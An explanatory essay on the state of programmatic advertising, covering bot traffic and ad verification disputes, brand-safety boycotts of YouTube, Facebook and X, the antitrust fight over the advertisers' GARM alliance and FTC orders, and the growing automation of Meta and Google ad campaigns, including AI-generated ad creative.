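A dispute in 2025 raised doubts about whether ad verification tools catch even the bots that are easy to detect. In March, Adalytics, a small firm that researches online ads, reported that ads for many large brands had loaded for bots over several years. Some of these bots identify themselves in the requests they send to websites, including the crawler of the HTTP Archive, a project that records how web pages are built. A filter needs only a list of names to recognize them. Yet ads reached them even where companies in the ad supply chain used tools from the leading verification firms, DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and HUMAN.

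DoubleVerify called the report misleading and sued Adalytics that May. The company argued that it removes declared bots from the count after an ad has run, so its clients don't pay for those impressions. Both accounts could be true, because records of a bot's visits can show that an ad loaded but not whether the advertiser later got its money back. Checking that would require the advertiser's invoices and impression records, which many companies in the 2023 study had been unable to get. Even if the advertiser was fully refunded, the filter that was supposed to prevent the purchase had failed.

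### Whether seeing the data restored control

The clearest improvement is the drop in spending on made-for-advertising sites. AdExchanger's *The ANA Says Advertisers Are Spending Way Less On MFA* described an early decline. These sites received 15% of spending in the original study, compared with 0.4% to 0.6% during 2025 and 1.1% in early 2026, according to the ANA's benchmark.

Part of that drop comes from a change in what advertisers buy. Connected television, which the ANA says has no made-for-advertising sites, made up almost half of spending in early 2026, while websites made up 42%. Even if the entire 1.1% went to websites, that would be only 2.6% of website spending. The benchmark also subtracts other losses first, which lowers the figure somewhat, and it can count only sites that someone has already identified. Still, none of these seems large enough to explain most of the drop.

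Advertisers achieved this without supervising individual purchases. Once researchers had named the sites, trade bodies agreed on a definition, and agencies and technology firms began to offer ways to block them. Software still chose the impressions, but it could now exclude those sites.

Limiting ads to a list of approved sites can also work. JPMorgan Chase cut its list from 400,000 sites a month to between 5,000 and 10,000 in 2017 and saw no decline in its performance measures and little change in price. General Motors, which had run ads on more than 800,000 web properties, tested lists of 15,000 and 4,000 with the same result. This is good evidence that the extra sites added little by the companies' own measures, but it doesn't show whether either company's ads caused any sales before or after the change.

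The ANA advised companies in 2023 to work with 75 to 100 trusted sellers, which together offer thousands of sites. Few advertisers seem to have narrowed their buying that far. In the first quarter of 2026, the better-performing half of advertisers in the benchmark still used about 33,000 sites and apps, and the other half about 67,000.

Curated deals have a more mixed record. In a private marketplace, a seller offers selected ad space to invited buyers, usually at a higher price. The 2023 study compared these deals with the open market.

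| Type of purchase | Price per thousand impressions | Impressions on made-for-advertising sites |
|---|---|---|
| Private deal, 1 to 10 sites | $6.03 | 0.02% |
| Private deal, 11 to 500 sites | $8.49 | 1.3% |
| Private deal, more than 500 sites | $5.52 | 19.8% |
| Open market | $2.75 | 26.8% |

The small private deals excluded these sites almost completely. The largest deals cost twice as much as the open market but contained nearly as many of these sites, so buyers were paying extra for very little screening. In early 2026, the better and worse halves of the benchmark both spent about 62% of their money through private deals, so using such deals alone can't explain the gap between them.

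Advertisers have saved little so far by using fewer intermediaries. Intermediaries took 29 cents of each advertising dollar in the 2023 study, 23.7 cents in late 2025 and 27.2 cents in the latest quarter.

The ANA attributes the success of the better-performing half of advertisers to deliberate choices. In its first-quarter report, it also argued that higher quality lowers prices, because that half paid $5.45 per thousand impressions and the rest paid $7.40. The ANA's figures for the next quarter contradicted this argument, as the better half paid $7.90 and the rest paid $6.55. Because the ANA sorts advertisers into halves by their results, these comparisons can't show which habits produced the results.

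MediaPost's *ANA Finds Programmatic 'Waste' Has Increased 34% In Two Years* (2025) meanwhile reports that the association's estimate of worldwide waste rose from $20 billion in 2023 to $26.8 billion in 2025. Waste can grow in dollars while shrinking as a share of spending if the market grows fast enough. Both estimates also extrapolate from a few dozen large advertisers to the whole world, so the 34% rise is weak evidence about control over spending.

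Individual companies offer more direct before-and-after evidence. Kimberly-Clark, which makes tissues and diapers, used its impression records to cut the cost of a usable impression by 31.4%. The ANA also reports that the company got 45.7% more usable impressions per dollar, which is the same result expressed differently (1 / 0.686 ≈ 1.457). The company had no comparison group, and prices in this market move a great deal. Across the benchmark, the cost of a usable impression fell 49% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, from $12.77 to $6.47 per thousand. Active management may explain some of Kimberly-Clark's saving, but its costs could have fallen that much without it.

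Usable impressions are also another target that software can optimize for. The ANA (2026) found that the measured viewability of the same connected television ad space could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how the measuring code was set up. An advertiser could therefore improve its score considerably by fixing the code, even if no more people saw its ads.

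## Brand-safety crises since 2017

Since 2017, large companies have several times withdrawn their ads from an entire platform after ads were found on content such as a terrorist group's video. Like an ad on a made-for-advertising site, such an ad wastes money, but it also pays whoever posted the video, and a newspaper may print a picture of the two together. Companies can respond by withdrawing because, although software chooses the placements, people still decide how much to spend with each platform.

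### The 2017 YouTube boycott

In February 2017 The Times of London reported that ads for well-known brands were running with videos from supporters of Islamic State and Combat 18, a violent pro-Nazi group. The advertisers included Mercedes-Benz, the supermarket Waitrose and the charity Marie Curie, according to IBTimes UK's *Big brands unwittingly advertising on Muslim extremist, white supremacist and porn websites*. Ads for Disney and Dropbox appeared on a website that hosted a banned preacher's lectures. An ad on a YouTube video earned the video's poster an average of $7.60 per thousand views.

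Nobody at these companies had chosen the videos their ads ran on. A car maker would ask Google to reach people who had been looking at cars, and Google's software identified them from their browsing history. When one of them opened an extremist's video that had ads turned on, the car maker's bid entered the auction to show that viewer an ad. Almost anyone could turn on ads at the time, and users were uploading about 400 hours of video a minute, so software did nearly all the checking. Advertisers could exclude sensitive topics, but the exclusions worked only if the software had identified the video's topic.

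Withdrawals accelerated in mid-March, after The Times published more examples. The British government suspended its YouTube ads "pending reassurances from Google" (Chapman, 2017, *UK Government pulls all its ads from YouTube*). Channel 4, Transport for London and L'Oréal also left (Degun, 2017, *UK government, advertisers pull YouTube ads*, lists others). The ad agency Havas then withdrew all 240 of its British clients. Havas spent about £35 million a year with Google in Britain (The Algemeiner, 2017, *Major Global Ad Agency Pulls UK Clients From Google Websites*), roughly half a percent of Google's British revenue. By March 21, more than 250 companies had suspended their advertising and Google had apologized (Mostrous, 2017, *Global brands shun Google over row over extremist content*). Large American advertisers, including AT&T and Johnson & Johnson, followed within days.

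Google promised to hire many more reviewers, develop software to help them and resolve complaints within hours, according to Fortune (2017). It also changed the default settings so that advertisers had to opt in to reach riskier videos, instead of having to exclude objectionable content. In April YouTube stopped running ads on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views. In January 2018 it raised the minimum to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year. Most owners of the affected channels had presumably done nothing wrong, and YouTube said that 99% of these channels had earned less than $100 in the previous year.

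These changes reduced the problem without ending it. In April 2018 CNN found ads from more than 300 companies and organizations on channels promoting white nationalism, pedophilia and other extreme content.

Most advertisers returned to YouTube without announcing it, so only a few return dates are public. Procter & Gamble returned in April 2018, after more than a year away. It limited its ads to fewer than 10,000 approved channels, down from about three million, according to The Wall Street Journal. AT&T returned in January 2019.

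Analysts at the bank Nomura estimated that the boycott could cost Google $750 million in 2017, under 1% of its revenue. The actual loss is unknown. Alphabet's revenue grew by 21% in the quarter after the withdrawals, and YouTube's ad revenue rose from $8.2 billion in 2017 to $11.2 billion in 2018. YouTube might have grown faster without the boycott, but its growth outweighed any lasting damage.

Philipp Schindler, then Google's chief business officer, told the news site Recode that the flagged videos had received less than a thousandth of a percent of the affected advertisers' impressions. For an advertiser that bought a billion impressions, that is fewer than 10,000. The figure covers only videos that someone had flagged, so the true share was higher. It may still have been tiny, and a company that judged its campaign by averages would never have noticed these placements.

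### Later withdrawals

In February 2019 Matt Watson, a YouTube user, showed that adults were leaving sexual comments on ordinary videos of children, and that YouTube's recommendations led from one such video to the next. Nestlé, Disney and others paused their ads, as did AT&T, which had returned to YouTube only about a month earlier. YouTube said that advertisers had spent less than $8,000 on the videos over 60 days, but within two weeks it had turned off comments on most videos featuring children. It acted much faster than in 2017, probably because advertisers were objecting to a feature it could turn off.

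The Facebook boycott of July 2020 had a much broader aim, which was to make Facebook do more about hate speech and misinformation. Civil rights groups asked companies to stop buying ads on Facebook for a month, and more than 1,000 publicly agreed. According to estimates by the research firm Pathmatics, reported by The New York Times, Facebook's 100 largest advertisers spent $221.4 million between July 1 and July 29, down from $251.4 million for the top 100 a year earlier. The nine that formally joined the boycott cut their spending from $26.2 million to about $500,000.

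The $30 million drop, which the pandemic may partly explain, was about 0.4% of Facebook's typical monthly ad revenue that summer. Facebook's ad revenue rose 22% in that quarter. The company agreed to an outside audit of its brand-safety controls and began labeling some rule-breaking posts by politicians, but it rejected broader demands. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told employees that the advertisers would return "soon enough".

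Many advertisers left Twitter, now called X, after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, and in July 2023 he said ad revenue had fallen by about half. In November 2023 Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, and the next day the watchdog group Media Matters published screenshots of large companies' ads beside pro-Nazi posts. IBM, Apple, Disney and others suspended their advertising. Bloomberg reported that X was heading for about $2.5 billion in ad sales that year, down from $4.5 billion in 2021.

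X accused Media Matters of engineering the screenshots by repeatedly refreshing the feed of an account that followed extremists and big brands. By X's count, fewer than 50 of that day's 5.5 billion ad impressions appeared beside the posts in the article. Those pairings were therefore rare, but the count doesn't measure how often ads ran beside similar posts. The companies that pulled their ads were also reacting to Musk's own statements, a problem no placement tool could have fixed. X sued Media Matters and, the following year, a group of advertisers. Several companies came back in 2024 and 2025, mostly with much smaller budgets.

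In February 2025 Adalytics, whose study of ads shown to bots appears above, reported that large companies' ads had run on ImgBB, a free image-hosting site where some pages held images of child sexual abuse. The American clearinghouse for such material had notified the site every year from 2021 to 2023. Google and Amazon, whose software had placed some of the ads, stopped placing ads there after senators and reporters asked about it. Leading verification firms had code running on the site's pages. Many advertisers couldn't have found the problem in their own records, which listed websites but not the addresses of individual pages. No boycott followed, perhaps because ad space on the open web is sold by many companies and advertisers had no single one to boycott.

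### How the safeguards work and fail

Advertisers begin by deciding what to avoid. In September 2018 a group of large ad agencies published a Brand Safety Floor, a list of content unfit for any advertising, such as piracy and spam. A second list, the Brand Suitability Framework, rated other content as low, medium or high risk and left the choice to each advertiser. An airline may want to avoid news of a plane crash, for example, while a clothing brand may not care, as the FTC's *Complaint* (2026) against three of the agencies explains. (The FTC is the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law.)

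Software must sort billions of pages and videos into these categories. Keyword blocklists are the crudest method, since an advertiser that blocks the word "shot" will avoid articles about basketball games as well as murders. Newer tools classify the whole page or the images and sound in a video.

A check before the bid looks up the page's category and stops the buying platform from bidding if the advertiser has excluded that category. If no one has classified the page yet because it is too new, the check may have to rely on the site's general reputation. After the auction, code delivered with the ad can examine the page again and show a blank space instead of the ad, though the advertiser may already have paid. The code can also let the ad run and record where it appeared, which helps with the next campaign. On YouTube or Facebook, outside firms that run these checks depend on the platform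 for much of their data.

An image-hosting site is especially difficult for brand-safety tools because its pages contain almost no text. Even good software makes many mistakes when harmful pages are rare. If 1,000 pages in a million are harmful, a tool that blocks 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will block 950 harmful pages and 19,980 harmless ones.

| | Harmful pages | Acceptable pages |
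|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 19,980 |
| Allowed | 50 | 979,020 |

About 95% of the blocked pages are acceptable, and 50 harmful ones still get through. A stricter setting might block 99% of the harmful pages and 10% of the others. It would stop another 40 harmful pages but wrongly block about 80,000 more acceptable ones. The advertiser loses very little because it can buy other impressions, while the owners of the blocked pages lose the revenue.

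Keyword blocking hurts news publishers most because they write about violence, disease and politics. In 2019 Vice Media said it would stop honoring blocks on 25 words, including "gay" and "Muslim", that kept ads off harmless articles. When the pandemic began, many advertisers blocked the word "coronavirus", and Newsworks, a trade body for British newspapers, estimated that its members would lose £50 million in three months. The software firm CHEQ and the economist Roberto Cavazos estimated that American publishers lost $2.8 billion in 2019 because of wrongly blocked articles. The net loss was probably smaller, because advertisers often move the money to other articles and CHEQ, which sells an alternative to keyword lists, had an interest in a high estimate.

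### Whether bad placements hurt the brand

Advertisers accept this blocking because they believe a bad placement damages their reputation. The evidence for that is mixed, and much of it comes from interested parties. In 2018 CHEQ and two units of the ad group IPG surveyed people who had seen ads beside offensive content and found them much less willing to buy the brand. In 2024 Stagwell, a marketing group that encourages companies to advertise in news, surveyed nearly 50,000 American adults and found that ads beside stories about crime, inflation or war did about as well as ads beside sports and entertainment.

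The two results are compatible, because a sober report about a murder is very different from a video celebrating one. Stagwell's result is a good reason to stop blocking news, but it provides little evidence about extremist videos. Both studies also relied on people's stated purchase intentions, recorded soon after they had to look at an ad they might otherwise have ignored.

In *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (Nature, 2024), Wajeeha Ahmad and colleagues measured an actual choice. They asked people to choose a gift card, then told some of them that the company they had picked advertised on misinformation sites. Those people were more likely to switch to another company's card. Because they learned about the ads from the researchers rather than by visiting the sites, the experiment measures the harm from publicity better than the harm from the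 placement itself.

Publicity about an ad's placement probably harms a brand more than the placement itself. For example, if 5,000 people see an ad beside an extremist video and one in ten thinks worse of the brand, 500 people do. If a newspaper with 400,000 readers prints a screenshot and one reader in a hundred reacts that way, 4,000 people do. A company that buys brand-safety software is therefore partly protecting itself from bad press. Some companies also don't want to fund extremists even if nobody finds out, and studies of brand damage aren't relevant to that concern.

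### What Procter & Gamble's cut showed

Procter & Gamble (P&G) is a much-quoted example of how little a company might lose by cutting digital advertising. Between April and June 2017, it cut its digital advertising by more than $100 million because of bots and objectionable placements. Jon Moeller, its chief financial officer, said the company had seen no slowdown in growth. Sales rose 2% that quarter, excluding currency effects and acquisitions. P&G later said it had cut $200 million over the whole year and reached 10% more people by spending the money elsewhere.

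This suggests that P&G had been buying a lot of worthless ads, but a real loss could have gone unnoticed in the sales figures. P&G sold about $16 billion of goods that quarter. If each dollar of the canceled ads had brought in $2 of sales, roughly enough to pay for itself at P&G's margins, canceling $100 million of them would have cost $200 million in sales, or 1.2% of the total. A new product or a rival's price cut can change sales by that much, and ads for a familiar detergent may affect sales over years.

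Unlike eBay in its search-ad experiment, P&G had no randomly chosen regions to compare. Its sales didn't change dramatically, but because it moved some of the money to other media, they don't show the effect of advertising less. P&G's experience is better evidence that a large company can drop its worst placements without serious harm to sales than that digital ads don't work.

### The legal fight over leaving together

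The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019. GARM turned the agencies' Floor and Framework into an international standard and pressed platforms to follow it. In August 2024 X sued the federation and several members, accusing them of organizing an illegal boycott. A company can generally stop buying ads for any reason, but an agreement among competitors to stop may be illegal. Two days after X sued, GARM said it would shut down because it couldn't afford the case, according to Webster (2024), in *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*.

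The antitrust argument is that advertisers are normally rivals, and a platform that upsets one can sell to another. If they all insist on the same terms, the platform has to accept them or lose most of its large customers. Yun (2026) argues in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* that when members of a trade association negotiate jointly, they directly harm the company they negotiate with.

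Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's lawsuit in March 2026. Her reasoning, quoted in Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, was that antitrust law protects competition rather than individual companies. X hadn't alleged that one of its competitors was behind the boycott. GARM was an organization of X's customers, not an intermediary between them and X, so their refusal to buy was "the equivalent of the advertiser-customers themselves deciding not to deal". Even if X had lost revenue or had to cut its prices, it hadn't suffered the kind of harm antitrust law covers (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform*, 2026). In a similar case brought by the video site Rumble, a court in the same district ruled that Rumble had sued in the wrong place and had failed to state a claim (JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied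 media company’s antitrust lawsuit*).

X has appealed, arguing that the judge "asked the wrong questions and gave the wrong answers" (Law360's *X Corp. Asks 5th Circ To Revive Advertiser Boycott Suit*). The Justice Department supports X (MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*, 2026). The American Antitrust Institute, which backs neither side, thinks Judge Boyle merged two questions. The first is whether X's losses are the kind an illegal boycott would cause, and the institute believes they are. The second is whether this boycott harmed competition. The institute takes no position on that question, and X could still lose the case on it. Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, saying X simply lost customers to competitors after Musk bought it (Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

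The federation settled with X in July 2026 and promised not to revive GARM or start anything similar, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). X obtained this promise even though it had lost the case in court four months earlier.

The FTC has pursued a different theory, in which the advertisers are the victims. Ad agencies compete to sell services that include keeping ads away from bad content. The FTC argues that by agreeing on one standard, the agencies stopped competing to offer better or cheaper protection. The six largest agencies handled 52% of American ad buying in 2023. The FTC cites a trade association official who said in 2018 that agencies "have to put competition aside" on safety. It also cites a 2021 GARM email that referred to the secrecy rule from the film *Fight Club*. In 2022 GARM added misinformation to the Floor, and the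 FTC alleges that GARM's leader wanted the definition to cover the conservative site Breitbart.

The agencies have settled rather than test this theory in court. In 2025 the FTC set two conditions on Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of its rival IPG. Omnicom may not withhold advertising from publishers because of their political views unless a client specifically asks it to, and it must accept a compliance monitor (FTC, 2025). WPP, Publicis and Dentsu accepted similar orders in April 2026, which a court has approved, and Havas followed (FTC).

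The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) binds WPP for ten years. WPP may not steer clients' spending based on a publisher's political views, on claims that it spreads misinformation or on an outside body's journalistic standards. A client can still request its own exclusion list on any of these grounds, but WPP can't offer that list to another client. The order doesn't cover purchases made by buying platforms, so their operators can presumably keep their own filters.

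Defenders of the advertisers say that refusing to fund speech is a form of free expression. Olson, a legal commentator interviewed by Ars Technica, said courts have been "extremely protective of the right to boycott for ideological reasons". Techdirt points out that X's own evidence included a message in which GARM's leader said decisions about where to advertise were "completely within the sphere of each member". A shared standard also lets a platform build one set of filters instead of six. Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* criticizes the FTC for attaching conditions about boycotts while ignoring harms the merger was more likely to cause.

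Both sides claim to defend the individual advertiser's choice. The FTC's orders formally preserve that choice but make it harder to exercise, because a client that wants to avoid conspiracy sites must now ask for its own list. A company the size of P&G can do that easily, but one with two people in marketing may accept whatever its agency or buying platform offers.

### When withdrawal works

An auction protects a platform from the loss of any one bidder. Suppose a car maker bids $10 for a thousand impressions, an insurer bids $9.50 and a shoe shop bids $9. In a second-price auction, the car maker wins and pays $9.50. If the car maker joins a boycott, the insurer wins and pays $9, so the platform loses only 50 cents of the $9.50 the car maker withdrew.

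Automated bidding speeds up the replacement of boycotting advertisers. When prices fall, software working toward a cost target buys more impressions, as long as budgets allow. The insurer ends up buying ad space the boycotters gave up without anyone there deciding to, and may not notice. Facebook had more than nine million advertisers in 2020, most of them small and many dependent on it for customers. Each had a reason to stay, since its own departure would change nothing and its rivals' departures made ads cheaper.

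Twitter relied more on big brands and had fewer small advertisers to fill the gap, so the departures hurt it badly. Advertisers still didn't gain much control over it, because its new owner preferred to lose the money and go to court. YouTube also wanted big brands, which were moving budgets there from television, and it responded more readily. Advertisers' demands of YouTube in 2017 and 2019 were also narrower than those of the Facebook boycott. YouTube could tighten its ad rules or turn off comments without changing its business, while Facebook would have had to change what billions of people could post.

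The legal settlements make joint action riskier, but the 2017 boycott may not have required it. The Times kept naming companies, so each had its own reason to leave before it was named. Newspapers can still name companies if someone finds the ads.

A pizzeria that spends $3,000 a month has no such influence. If it left YouTube over an offensive video, Google would lose no measurable revenue, and the pizzeria might lose customers. But it gained from the larger companies' withdrawal because Google changed the default settings for all advertisers. Google now keeps the pizzeria's ads off the riskiest videos even if the owner has never opened the settings page.

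## AI-made ads and campaigns automated from end to end

An advertiser that doesn't change its campaign settings leaves those decisions to whoever chose the defaults. Defaults can keep ads off risky videos, but Google and Meta have also used them to automate more of each campaign, including the ad's images and text.

### How Advantage+ works

Meta uses the name Advantage for features that widen a choice the advertiser has made, and Advantage+ for features that replace the choice. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) traces Advantage+ to Apple's privacy changes of April 2021, after which Meta could no longer follow most iPhone users from an ad to a purchase. Meta had to estimate which ads had led to purchases, which takes more data than any one advertiser has.

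A campaign counts as Advantage+ only if it aims at sales, app installs or leads (contact details of possible customers) and the advertiser leaves three settings to the software.

| Setting | What the software decides | What ends Advantage+ status |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | How to divide one campaign budget among groups of ads | Fixing a separate budget for each group |
| Audience | Who sees the ads | Insisting on a narrow age range, a gender or a customer list |
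| Placement | Where ads run on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, Threads and outside apps | Excluding any placement for that campaign |

The advertiser can still set a cost goal, a maximum bid or a minimum return on ad spend. Meta recommends setting none of these. The software then tries to get as many conversions as the budget will buy, however much the last ones cost.

The software treats most of what an advertiser enters about its audience as a suggestion. Suppose a wine shop in Ohio asks for women aged 40 to 60. If the software predicts that 30-year-old men are more likely to buy, it can show most of the ads to them instead. But it can't show ads to anyone outside Ohio or below the shop's minimum age, because those two settings remain firm limits.

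Advantage+ status is all or nothing, so a campaign loses it if the shop excludes one placement, even if the software still chooses the audience and divides the budget. Account-wide exclusions don't count. If Meta's $75 billion run rate covers only campaigns with this status, it leaves out many that are almost as automated.

Two other systems affect every ad on Meta, whether or not the campaign is Advantage+. One is Andromeda, a retrieval system that Meta announced in December 2024. While a page loads, it narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand candidates. Because it has to work so fast, it misses some ads that a slower search would have kept. Meta reported that Andromeda improved recall, the share of good candidates that survive this step, by 6%. If that is a relative gain and the old system kept 800 of the best 1,000 ads for a viewer, Andromeda keeps 848.

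A second system, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), then helps rank the candidates by predicting how the viewer will respond. In late 2025 Meta doubled the number of chips it used to train GEM and let the model use longer records of people's activity on its apps. Meta credits these changes with 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook and over 1% more conversions on Instagram. Such changes can also affect who sees an ad, and at what price, even when the advertiser's settings stay the same.

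### Performance Max and AI Max

Google's Performance Max spreads one budget across search results, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and the other places where Google sells ads. When Google opened the product to all advertisers in 2021, they had few ways to see or steer what it did. Google has since added more controls, many of them in 2025 (Google, 2025).

| Control or report | At launch | By December 2025 |
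|---|---|---|
| Negative keywords for one campaign | Only through Google's staff | Up to 10,000, for search and shopping ads |
| Results by channel | None | Cost and results for each channel |
| Searches that triggered ads | Broad categories | The same detail as in ordinary search campaigns |
| Device, age and gender | Chosen by software | Advertiser can restrict them |
| Text and landing pages picked by software | Little detail | Advertiser can see and remove them |

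These additions reverse a decision to withhold information, and they came while the product was growing, so complete automation was evidently not a technical requirement. The new controls still have gaps. A pizzeria can now use negative keywords to keep its ads off searches for frozen pizza, but those keywords don't apply to YouTube. The court records also showed that ordinary search reports leave out rare searches.

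The channel report also gives an advertiser more information than control. Say the pizzeria's $3,000 buys 300 orders at an average of $10. The report might show that $2,000 went to search ads and brought in 270 orders at about $7.40 each, while $1,000 went to YouTube and brought in 30 at about $33. The owner may want to stop the videos, but Google's list includes only a report for Performance Max. The setting it lists for choosing channels is for another type of campaign, called Demand Gen. The owner could move the money to an ordinary search campaign, but that might be a mistake. Some people who saw a video may have searched for the pizzeria later, and attribution may have credited their orders to the search ad.

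AI Max, which Google introduced in May 2025, automates less. It is a set of features that an advertiser can switch on inside an ordinary search campaign, so the money still goes only to search ads. The software looks for relevant searches beyond the advertiser's keywords, rewrites the ad's text to suit each search and can send people to a different page of the advertiser's site. At launch, Google said that advertisers typically got 14% more conversions, or sales value, at a similar cost. That figure comes from Google's own data and counts conversions credited to the ads. Google also lets advertisers run experiments on AI Max, and it has been testing written guidelines that restrict what the software may write.

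A new Google feature called Smart Bidding Exploration lets the company's software bid on unfamiliar searches at a lower return than the advertiser's target. The advertiser sets a tolerance, the percentage by which the target may fall. Google reports that campaigns with the feature get 19% more conversions on average, and it is extending the feature to Performance Max campaigns that don't use a product list, according to MediaPost's *Google Ads, Platforms See Major Bidding Changes*.

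More conversions can mean less profit. Suppose a shop with a target ROAS of 4 spends $10,000 and gets $40,000 of sales. A tolerance of 20% allows the return to fall to 3.2. If the shop then spends $15,000 and gets $48,000 of sales, the extra $5,000 has bought only $8,000 of sales. At a margin of 40%, those sales bring in $3,200, so the shop loses $1,800 on them. A tolerance at least makes the trade-off explicit, and the shop can set a small one.

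### How Meta's defaults changed

Meta's changes since early 2025 have mostly gone toward more automation, as Rijo's history of the product shows.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Advertisers can no longer exclude people by detailed traits such as interests |
| September to October 2025 | Ads built from product catalogs use "dynamic media" unless the advertiser opts out |
| October 2025 | Meta stops accepting new campaigns of its older shopping and app types |
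| October 2025 | By default, software may spend up to 5% of a budget on a placement the advertiser excluded |
| May 2026 | Meta closes the last technical route for creating the older campaigns |
| October 2026 | Meta schedules product browsing to start in ads that are already running |

The older shopping campaigns were an early form of Advantage+, so closing them didn't force anyone to give up manual buying. But advertisers did lose the option to cap the share of a campaign's budget that went to existing customers, and the new structure has no equivalent. Such a cap can be useful because frequent buyers may hardly respond to ads, as eBay found.

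Meta said that campaigns performed 22% better without the detailed exclusions. This is plausible because a person's guess about who won't buy is often wrong, and each exclusion shrinks the pool of cheap impressions. But some exclusions have other purposes. A casino, for example, might want to avoid people interested in addiction recovery, even if they would be profitable customers.

With product browsing, someone who taps an ad may first see product details and suggestions inside Facebook or Instagram instead of going straight to the advertiser's site. According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta will turn on product browsing in existing ads on October 28*, advertisers seem to have received the notice around October 14. They had two weeks to opt out with a button, though they could also switch the feature off later in each ad's settings. The change was due 30 days before Black Friday, when many shops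 would rather not have their ads work differently.

### Who produced the performance figures

The notice about product browsing cited an experiment that Meta ran in August 2026 with about 117,700 advertisers. On average, businesses got 3% more conversions with the feature, and Meta reported more than 99% confidence in the improvement. That confidence applies only to the average, which would also be a 3% gain if 60% of the businesses gained 10% and the other 40% lost 7.5%. With so many advertisers in the test, Meta could probably have said which kinds gained and which lost. The notice mentions only that they came from "3+ verticals", or industries, including online shops and consumer goods.

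The first figure for Advantage+ shopping campaigns came from a much smaller study of 15 A/B tests. When Meta launched the campaigns in August 2022, it reported that their cost per purchase was 12% lower than that of advertisers' usual campaigns. Fifteen tests are enough for a rough average but too few to show much about which companies benefit. More importantly, a lower cost per purchase doesn't show that the ads caused more purchases. Showing that would require a holdout group for each campaign.

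### AI-made ads in trials

By Meta's count, about 9 million small businesses were using its AI tools for making ads by mid-2026. This number is hard to interpret because Meta applies some of the tools by default, so a business may not know it is using them, for example when the software brightens a photograph. Meta's video generation tools alone reached a revenue run rate of $10 billion in late 2025, which was 4% or 5% of its ad revenue. That figure presumably measures spending on ads that used the tools, since Meta earns its money from showing ads.

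Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues at Meta described a large trial in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Meta already had a language model that suggested variations on an advertiser's text, and the advertiser chose which ones to run. That model had learned by imitating examples of good ad writing. To train a new one, AdLlama, the researchers first used click data from past ads to build a separate model that predicted which of two texts would get more clicks. They then adjusted AdLlama to write texts that the predictive model scored highly.

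Meta randomly assigned nearly 35,000 advertisers to use either AdLlama or a comparison model for ten weeks. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, equivalent to 1,067 clicks instead of 1,000 from the same number of impressions. If the two models were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

The trial is good evidence that training a model on clicks helps it write ads that get more clicks. It compared one AI model with another, so it doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better than a person. Clicks are also an imperfect goal, because a writer rewarded for them, human or AI, may learn to attract curious people who never buy. AdLlama learned from what worked across Facebook, so a shop that uses it benefits from its rivals' experience, as they do from the shop's.

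In *The Power of Generative Marketing* (2025), university researchers Hartmann, Exner and Domdey reported a field test with more than 173,000 impressions, in which an AI-made banner had a click rate up to 50% higher than a human-made one. The test shows that AI can produce a competitive ad, but not how often it does. At a click rate of 1%, that many impressions would yield about 1,700 clicks, enough to compare click rates but probably too few to compare sales.

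Lee, Todri and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, found that ads AI created from scratch outperformed those by human experts, with a click rate about 19% higher in the field. Ads that a person had designed and AI then modified did no better than the originals. If that holds generally, it is a problem for platforms, because many of their automatic features modify finished ads. Divergent delivery can also affect the results of field tests like these if the platform's software chooses who sees each ad.

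The same study found that disclosing the use of AI made the ads nearly a third less effective. Advertisers therefore have a reason not to disclose it, and most seem not to. Resemble AI, which sells software for detecting AI-made media, examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files, about one in 11. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports that only two of them disclosed the use of AI, although labeling rules in New York and the European Union already apply to ads. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of genuine files, about a fifth of the flagged ones contain no AI media, but disclosure would still be extremely rare.

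### Meta's aim of full automation by the end of 2026

In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta wanted to let brands create and target ads entirely with AI by the end of 2026. A business would supply a picture of its product and a budget, and the software would make the ad and choose who sees it.

By early November 2026, Meta had automated most of the individual steps of an ad campaign. Advantage+ handles audience, placement and the division of the budget, and other tools write text and generate images and video. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* that in June 2026 Meta began offering selected advertisers a system that studies a brand's earlier ads, generates new ones in the same style and tests them. But Muse Image, Meta's newer image generator, had not reached the Advantage+ creative tools by November 9, according to *Brainlabs warns Meta's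 AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked* (Rijo, 2026). A small shop can already get close to what the Journal described, but a large brand that cares about every detail of its ads can't, because someone still has to check what the software makes.

### Changes that advertisers say they didn't request

The bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its Meta ads that nobody at the company had made. An account update had switched on a generative AI feature, which added the drawing to the finished ad. The company complained that Meta had "'enhanced' (or ruined, really)" the ad without telling it, and has since turned off all of Meta's AI ad features (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*). The agency Exverus told Adweek, a trade magazine, that Meta's software had added links, translated text and generated images from brands'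 own photos, sometimes when nobody had enabled the features. The agency withdrew live ads to remove the changes.

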